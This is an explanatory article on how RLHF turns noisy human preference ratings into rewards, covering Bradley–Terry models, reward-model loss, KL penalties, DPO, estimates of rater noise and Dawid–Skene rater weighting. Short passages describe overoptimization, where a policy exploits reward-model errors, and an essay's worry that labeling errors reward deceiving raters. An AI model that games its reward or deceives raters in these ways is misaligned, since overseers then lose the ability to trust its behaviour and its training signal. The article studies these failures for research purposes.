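# Setting rewards when the quality of training data and human raters is uncertain

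## How estimates of quality become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human judgments of its output. A developer collects judgments about which of several answers is better, fits a model that predicts those judgments, and then trains the system to produce answers that the fitted model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to write down, and notes that it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers now use RLHF alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with a verifier, which is a program or model that checks a response and returns a reward, usually 0 or 1.

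Nobody can directly observe an answer's true quality, the value that a rating or score should measure, so developers work with estimates of it. Each stage of training takes the previous stage's estimate as input, including any errors in it.

"Reward" has two senses here. In training, a reward is a number that tells the learning algorithm how good a response was. In the market that supplies the judgments, it is the fee that a company pays to a rater (a person paid to judge model outputs) or to someone who contributes data. Setting either kind of reward requires an estimate of quality, because the training score should rise with the quality of the response and the fee with the quality of the label. Checking a label usually takes a second judgment, which may also be wrong. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course describes a typical contract for human data as costing about $500,000, with the buyer throwing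 out much of the first batches. In the rest of this section, "reward" means the training score.

### From a comparison to a score

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, are called a preference pair.

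Zuma left office in 2018, so the facts support the preferred answer, but that answer is also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't show which of these properties made it the preferred one, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn any of them.

Someone has to estimate quality even before the rater sees a pair, to decide which prompts and answers are worth comparing. For InstructGPT, which later RLHF pipelines drew on, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, took at most 200 from any one user, and asked raters to skip prompts whose task was very unclear (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Such choices affect what a model can learn from the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn to prefer a certain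 format but learn nothing about subtle truthfulness. The Zuma pair comes close to that case.

The rater's judgment is the next stand-in for true quality. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could read a prompt differently from how the user meant it. Using the judgment as a reward also assumes that the rater is reliable. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, and in effect took a good result as evidence for the quality of all their later work. The training formula treated every rater's comparisons the same way, although the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

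To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of a response, an unbounded number that represents its quality. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer a reward of 0. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 raters in 100 will choose Ramaphosa and 18 will choose Zuma.

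The formula therefore allows for some disagreement, and for more when two answers are close in quality. It has no separate term for a rater who clicks the wrong button, and it treats all raters as equally reliable. Liu and colleagues describe an extension that multiplies the reward difference by a reliability number for each rater. Lowering that number from the usual 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of the Ramaphosa answer winning from 0.82 to 0.68.

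In this model, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.82, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. An answer to a history question and a poem may therefore both have a reward of 1.5 but differ in quality.

The reward model, which predicts the score a response deserves, is typically a language model whose last layer has given way to one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters, $\theta$, to make this loss as small as possible:

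$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The preferred response is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. This is the loss for logistic regression on reward differences. When the model gives both answers the same score, the loss on the pair is 0.69. When it scores the preferred answer 1.5 higher, the loss is 0.20. If the rater had clicked on Zuma by mistake, the same two scores would give a loss of 1.70, and training would push them toward each other. A correct label that the model has not yet fit can give the same loss, so the loss alone can't be used to identify mistaken labels.

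Developers usually check a reward model against further labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and found that their reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop is good evidence that the models had not merely memorized the habits of particular people. It is weaker evidence about true quality, since a model that predicted an error shared by all five groups would be counted as correct in both figures. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it measures how well a model predicts preferences, while the goal is to produce a good system by training on the model's scores.

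### From a score to a policy

In the last stage the developer trains the policy, the model that produces the responses. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's score is now a proxy reward, which training maximizes in place of true quality. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

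where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which it started, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy gives. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved: for each answer it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and averages these over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

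For simplicity, suppose the two answers about South Africa are the only possible ones. Suppose also that the starting model names Ramaphosa 40% of the time and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The rewards are still 1.5 and 0.

| Policy | Probability of "Ramaphosa" | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Best policy under the objective | 0.93 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
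| Always "Ramaphosa" | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

The policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer earns the most reward but does worse on the objective, because the last seven percentage points of probability add more penalty than reward. With a smaller $\beta$, the best policy comes closer to always giving that answer.

The penalty is useful when the score is wrong, unlike in this example, where the correct answer has the higher score. A policy under training will find answers that the reward model overrates, and beyond some point true quality levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, and Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty is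 imprecise, though, because it depends on how far the policy has moved, whereas shrinkage and pessimism, two rules for adjusting a score, depend on how uncertain the score is.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

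The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each answer's old probability by an amount that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, 0.40 times $e^3$ is 8.03 and 0.60 times $e^0$ is 0.60, and 8.03 out of a total of 8.63 gives the 0.93 in the table. The calculation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, the equation says that $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

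$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier formulas, except that $\theta$ now stands for the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. After training has raised the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 0.40 to 0.93 and lowered that of the Zuma answer from 0.60 to 0.07, the logarithms are 0.84 and −2.15. Multiplying their difference, 2.99, by a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives 1.50, so the loss is 0.20, the same as for the reward model.

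Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model, but the policy still encodes an estimate of quality as an implicit reward. A wrong label also affects the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight in the policy update the more strongly the implicit reward disagrees with its label. If the implicit reward scores the better response 1.5 higher than the worse one, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.18 and a reversed one has a weight of 0.82, more than four times as much.

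### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

Whether collecting more labels makes up for wrong ones depends on the kind of error. Random errors don't depend on anything about the content being judged except perhaps its true quality, while systematic errors depend on some other property of the content or the situation, such as the length of an answer.

Take two answers that raters score out of 10. The short one has a true quality of 7.0 and the long one 6.5. Each score misses the truth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points (a bell curve, say). One rating of each answer puts them in the right order only 57% of the time. If 100 raters score both and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of each average falls to 2/√100, or 0.2, and the averages come out in the right order 96% of the time. Now let every rater also give the long answer one extra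 point for looking thorough. The averages settle near 7.0 and 7.5. A single pair of ratings gets the order wrong 57% of the time, and the average of 100 gets it wrong 96% of the time. Averaging has removed the scatter and kept the extra point, and the developer ends up with a confident mistake. (Had the raters added a point to both answers, the comparison would have come out unharmed, since only differences count.)

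Raters' errors can also be correlated. When one rater scores an answer too high, others tend to do so as well, perhaps because they all misread the same instruction. The variance of an average of $n$ ratings is then $s^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one rating and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors. If $s$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.66 instead of 0.2, about the same as the average of nine independent ratings. Adding raters on the same prompt would hardly help, but adding prompts might if each misreading is confined to one prompt.

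Ouyang and colleagues found another source of correlation. Their raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 preference pairs per ranking. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset as if they were independent observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this.

The final test can also miss errors that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warns that it is "perilous" to have the same group of people train and evaluate a model. A good result shows that the model fits their ratings, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they rate.

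Some researchers go further and describe alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend, as largely a matter of such errors. The online essay *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* proposes that "outer alignment", the part of the task that concerns the training objective, is a problem of data quality, solved if the data correctly favor aligned over unaligned behavior. Its author worries about answers too difficult for people to judge, where errors reward deceiving the rater, but also about ordinary carelessness in carrying out an otherwise sound plan. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, have since called for research to shift toward the data, arguing that current work concentrates on algorithms and loss functions.

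A commenter on the essay objected that perfect labels are no solution, because a real solution has to work with data of obtainable quality and generalize beyond it. The author replied that, for a generic objective such as reinforcement learning, outer alignment is by definition equivalent to good enough data, and that behavior in new situations is a separate problem. This holds as a definition, but in RLHF both problems arise in the reward model, which has to score whatever the policy produces, including answers unlike any that raters have compared. The scores for such answers are extrapolations, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as underdetermined by the data, and cleaner labels on the existing pairs would not determine them.

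## How noisy human ratings are

Preference datasets don't record which labels are wrong. Researchers estimate the noise rate (ε), the probability that a label is the opposite of the correct one, by comparing the labels with a second rater's choices, the same rater's choices some days later, an expert's judgment, the scores of several reward models, or a classifier's predictions. The estimates vary widely. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the share of suspect labels ranges from 7% to 39%, depending on the method.

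### Agreement between raters

The simplest check is to give two raters the same preference pairs and count how often they agree. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every pair has one correct label and that both raters err independently at the rate ε. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

Setting this to 0.726 gives an ε of about 0.16, or roughly one wrong label in six. The estimate depends on the two assumptions. Raters who tend to make the same mistakes agree more often than independent raters would, so the true ε would be higher. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, ε isn't an error rate.

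Some agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 preference pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. Then suppose they sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe, agree on 86, and each call 90 of them safe. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. They agreed more often on the second task, but kappa is less than half as large.

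In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend measures of agreement that correct for chance over plain percentages. Cohen's kappa is suited to two raters, Fleiss's kappa to larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha to groups in which people rate different items.

Measures of agreement that correct for chance, such as kappa, can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because two raters who accept that often would agree exactly as much by chance. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that judge their own answers, has similarly lopsided ratings, so it also reports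 that all three raters agreed on 81% of items.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by violence and pursued agreement so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Averages can also be reproducible and still be biased. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human judgments of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and found that the halves' average preferences matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 for ads labeled as such and 0.966 for unlabeled ones. A bias shared by all the raters would appear in both halves and leave these figures high.

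### Repeats, experts and known answers

Asking the same person to repeat a rating measures noise separately from differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They preferred the same response in 17 of the 29 cases where their first preference had been slight, compared with 34 of the other 46. The scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. A developer who collects each label once would still record many of these slight preferences as if they were firm.

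Raters can also disagree with one another even when each is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were. Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.373 for overall similarity, but individual raters gave stable scores when they later saw the same pairs in reversed order. Careless raters would have done badly on both checks, so these raters probably had different ideas of what "similar" means. Preference ratings may behave differently, but the result shows why low agreement alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

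Raters can be checked against expert labels, provided that the experts are right. The *Play Favorites* team compared its raters with a more highly trained group on 210 answers. Such comparisons can make raters look more accurate than they are if the raters were selected for agreeing with the experts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Later agreement between the two groups would be weak evidence that either was right.

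In a simulation, researchers can check human labels against the programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) did this for the Adroit tasks, which involve a simulated robot hand. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls the labels exceptionally noisy, but random labels would contradict the reward only half the time. A rate clearly above half suggests that the raters used a different standard from the programmed one, or that something reversed the labels.

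### A committee of reward models

A dataset of well over 100,000 pairs is too large for experts to recheck, but reward models can do it. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight of the best performers on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, to score the answers in HH-RLHF. For each pair, they counted how many of the eight models gave the human rater's preferred answer the higher score. None did for 7.11% of pairs, and only one to three did for another 18.66%, so a majority of the models disagreed with the human rater on more than a quarter of pairs. All eight agreed with the human rater on just 37.07%.

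Eight models guessing independently would all oppose a label about once in 256 pairs, or 0.4% of the time. The actual figure is far higher, so the models share something, which may be knowledge of what makes a good answer or a bias from similar training data. We can't tell which from the vote count.

Yeh and colleagues had three people re-rate 160 pairs, 40 from each level of committee support, and let them answer that both responses were good or both were bad. These people agreed with the original label more often when more models had agreed with it. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred a reply that suggested talking with the dog about what it needs over one that recommended a large bed and toys. All eight models disagreed with that label.

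From these ratings and the raters' written reasons, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability, which they later used to clean the dataset:

| Source of unreliability | All eight models and most re-raters opposed the label | Re-raters found both answers bad | Re-raters disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
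| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Mislabeling, meaning a clear mistake by the original rater, explains most of the labels in the first column but almost none of the cases in which people disagreed among themselves. Even if the 64% held for every label that all eight models opposed, clear mistakes in that group would amount to less than 5% of the dataset. The sample is too small for a precise figure, and mistakes elsewhere would add to the total. Still, calling over a quarter of the labels unreliable is a much broader claim than calling them wrong. Some of these labels are for pairs of bad answers, where the original raters had no correct choice and the models had no way to indicate this.

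### Statistical flags

A cheaper method looks for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the open-source library Cleanlab to estimate the noise in five datasets, as motivation for SelectiveRM, its method of training on noisy labels. Cleanlab works from a classifier's predictions, ideally on examples the classifier wasn't trained on. It flags a label when the classifier favors a different one and is at least as confident as it typically is for that other label. The estimated noise rate is the number of flags divided by the number of samples.

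| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues describe the two highest figures as a sign of severe corruption, but the way they labeled the data offers a more ordinary explanation. Their method scores each response on its own rather than in comparison with another, and for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback they turned numerical scores into two classes by splitting each dataset at its median. Responses just above and just below the median therefore get opposite labels, and a flag on either may mean only that its score was near the median.

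HH-RLHF has no such scores, only pairs with a chosen and a rejected answer. Its training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that each response was entered separately with "chosen" or "rejected" as its label. But preference labels, like Bradley–Terry rewards, have no common zero point across prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers worth 9 and 8 out of 10, and another has answers worth 3 and 2. The 8 is labeled "rejected" and the 3 "chosen", though the 8 is far better. A classifier that judged quality perfectly would disagree with both of those labels, even though neither rater made a mistake.

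SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, has a rate close to 50%. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half of the labels when the two labels are equally common. The SHP rate may therefore mean that it is hard to tell from a single comment whether it won its comparison.

The classifier can also miss wrong labels. If raters consistently prefer long answers to accurate ones, the classifier learns to predict that preference and doesn't flag the resulting labels. The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF shows that its labels are easy to predict from the text, which would be true whether they were accurate or consistently biased.

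### Error, taste, or no settled preference

All these estimates depend on what counts as the correct label, and researchers disagree about whether preference data has one. Kraus and Kroll argue that it depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error and should be removed. Identifying sexist language draws on a rater's experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement as information. But they don't accept every label in such tasks, because raters misread instructions and lose concentration on subjective questions too.

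In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about preference pairs. "What's the best season of the year?" has several acceptable answers, so one rater's choice of fall over summer is weak evidence of what the next user will prefer. The researchers asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs, how many of ten people would prefer each answer, and compared the estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The estimates are themselves guesses about other people's tastes, but the gap is what one would expect if a single rater's choice is a poor guide to what others prefer when tastes differ.

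If raters disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote discards the minority's preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each rater's labels, which are needed to model individual raters. HelpSteer2's developers did this after first releasing only averages over five raters.

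Both views assume that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), drawing on survey research that goes back to the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse found then that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a "non-attitude". They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and from a measurement artifact, such as a misread task. Only a genuine preference should stay stable over time and across different wordings of the question.

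Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence includes 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored the identical prompt and answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, where the content gives no basis for a preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, where it gives some basis. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Their finding that inconsistency on generic content was always a non-attitude follows largely from how they defined the two categories.

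It's also unclear how common the problem is. Of 683 pairs of similar items from PRISM, the paper counts 136 (20%) with scores at least 15 points apart, but it reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs. For both figures to be right, those 136 pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, whereas the 44 exact repeats differed by 35.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, to compare ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Raters who were more consistent than the median also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, since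 a rater who gives nearly every prompt the maximum harm rating is also very consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a statistical model with separate parameters for each rater could account for the inconsistency. They concede that such models exist but argue that an empty answer needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that standard noise models handle inconsistency poorly when it leans toward lower harm ratings. The second argument is weaker, because a model can represent such a lean by giving each rater a severity term. They also consider the objection that errors average out over many ratings, and respond that errors tied to wording may not average out.

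The researchers also respond to the objection that the inconsistency comes from inattention. They say it persists among raters who pass attention checks, and varies with content and wording in a way that pure carelessness would not. To limit costs, they suggest that repeating a small subset of items may be enough. They leave open whether human ratings will matter less as verifiers become more common, how common non-attitudes are in other datasets, and whether filtering out non-attitudes would produce better reward models.

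### The rater-state hypothesis

Agreement statistics are least useful when the same working conditions push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that this may be happening. Raters under sustained psychological strain, for instance from reading about abuse and self-harm, might come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical help. The hypothesis is untested. The documented cases of strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who compare answers for RLHF.

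They use a simple calculation to argue for taking it seriously. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in a strained state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the average probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f$ at 0.20 and $\delta$ at 0.15, an average of 0.50 would rise to 0.53, equivalent to a reward difference of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, because the error is systematic.

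Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters were in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their average rating would be about as precise as the average from 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

The paper makes five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
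2. Affected models show the comforting style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts.
4. On prompts from distressed users, affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean toward supportive engagement over formulaic refusal.

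Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about finished models, and a company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately choosing a warm style. A planned pilot on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B would test whether the proposed measures of style work, but not what causes the style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it against the hypothesis if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. They also suggest an experiment comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could retraumatize the participants.

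## Estimating how reliable each rater is

A dataset's noise rate is an average over raters whose accuracy may vary widely. If a developer knew which raters were accurate, it could give their labels more weight, send them the difficult pairs, and stop hiring the others. But scoring the raters requires correct labels, which the developer can't identify without knowing which raters to trust.

### The Dawid–Skene method

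In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often individual observers make errors in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. Their method alternates between a label step, which uses the raters' estimated accuracies to calculate how probable each label is, and an accuracy step, which uses those probabilities to estimate how often each rater was right. This method is a case of expectation–maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden quantities. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure".

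Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze a simple version with two possible labels and a single accuracy for each rater. For a preference pair, label 1 could mean that the left-hand answer is better and label 0 that the right-hand one is. The two steps are then

$$\frac{y_j}{1-y_j} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{2X_{ij}-1}, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[X_{ij}\,y_j + (1-X_{ij})(1-y_j)\big]$$

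where $X_{ij}$ is the label that rater $i$ gave to item $j$, $p_i$ is that rater's accuracy, $y_j$ is the probability that the correct label is 1, and there are $n$ raters and $m$ items. The formulas assume that raters err independently and that both labels are equally likely before anyone votes.

Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers answer A, while two raters with accuracies of 0.6 prefer answer B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, although a majority vote would choose B.

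The label step amounts to a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy $p_i$ has a weight of $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one. A rater who tosses a coin has a weight of 0. A rater who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote counts in favor of the answer they rejected.

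In practice the developer doesn't know the accuracies. Call the strong rater A and the other two B and C, and suppose they all label 100 pairs, with each pattern of votes appearing as often as its probability predicts. All three agree on 34 pairs. A disagrees with the other two on 18, B on 24, and C on 24. These counts are all that the developer has. If it starts by treating the majority's choice as correct, A seems to be right on 82 pairs and B and C on 76 each. The two steps then take over:

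| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right against B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Eventually | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The method takes six rounds to start favoring A, so "slow" is accurate. The estimates can improve without any correct labels because agreement between raters gives information about their reliability. A agrees with B and with C on 58 pairs each, but B and C agree on only 52, slightly more than expected by chance. This pattern fits A being a good rater and B and C being poor ones.

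A single accuracy figure is too crude when a rater makes one kind of mistake more than another, such as missing half of the unsafe answers but never flagging a safe one. Dawid and Skene's full method gives each rater a table of error rates, which shows how likely the rater is to choose each possible label for each correct label. Annotation software still offers this method. Toloka's documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* lists the same two steps, using a full error table for each rater.

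The method's result depends on where it starts, because its objective can have several local optima. One ambiguity is unavoidable, since switching every label and changing every accuracy $p$ to $1-p$ leaves the data exactly as probable. Gao and Zhou resolve it by assuming that the raters' average accuracy is above one half. This is usually safe, but it would fail for the robot-hand labels that contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time. To avoid poor local optima, *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) computes a first estimate with a spectral method, a technique from linear algebra, and then refines it with EM. The paper proves that this combination converges at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

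The advantage of weighting over a majority vote depends on the mix of raters. Suppose three of 100 raters are always right and the other 97 toss coins. A majority vote is correct only about 62% of the time, while a vote weighted by the true accuracies is always correct. Gao and Zhou construct a similar case, in which most raters are spammers and majority voting keeps making errors however many raters join. With a suitable starting point, the error of the Dawid–Skene estimate falls exponentially with the number of raters. Gao and Zhou also point out that majority voting is more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong.

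### Reliability when there is no correct label

Preference data often lack a correct label in this sense. The Bradley–Terry model gives only the probability of each choice, so a rater's reliability has to change that probability. In this section, "reward" means the training score. The reliability number that Liu, Shi and Sun describe does this by scaling the reward difference. Its inverse is the rater's temperature, $T_j$:

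$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{T_j}\right)$$

A temperature of 1 gives the standard model. As the temperature rises, the rater's choices become more random, and as it approaches 0, they always pick the response with the higher reward.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe unreliability as a matter of attention. In their model, a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η, the rater's attentiveness, and otherwise tosses a coin. Combined with the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

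$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \eta_j\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) + \frac{1-\eta_j}{2}$$

The two models can look the same on pairs of middling difficulty but differ on easy ones:

| Reward difference | Standard rater | Temperature 2 | Attentiveness 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

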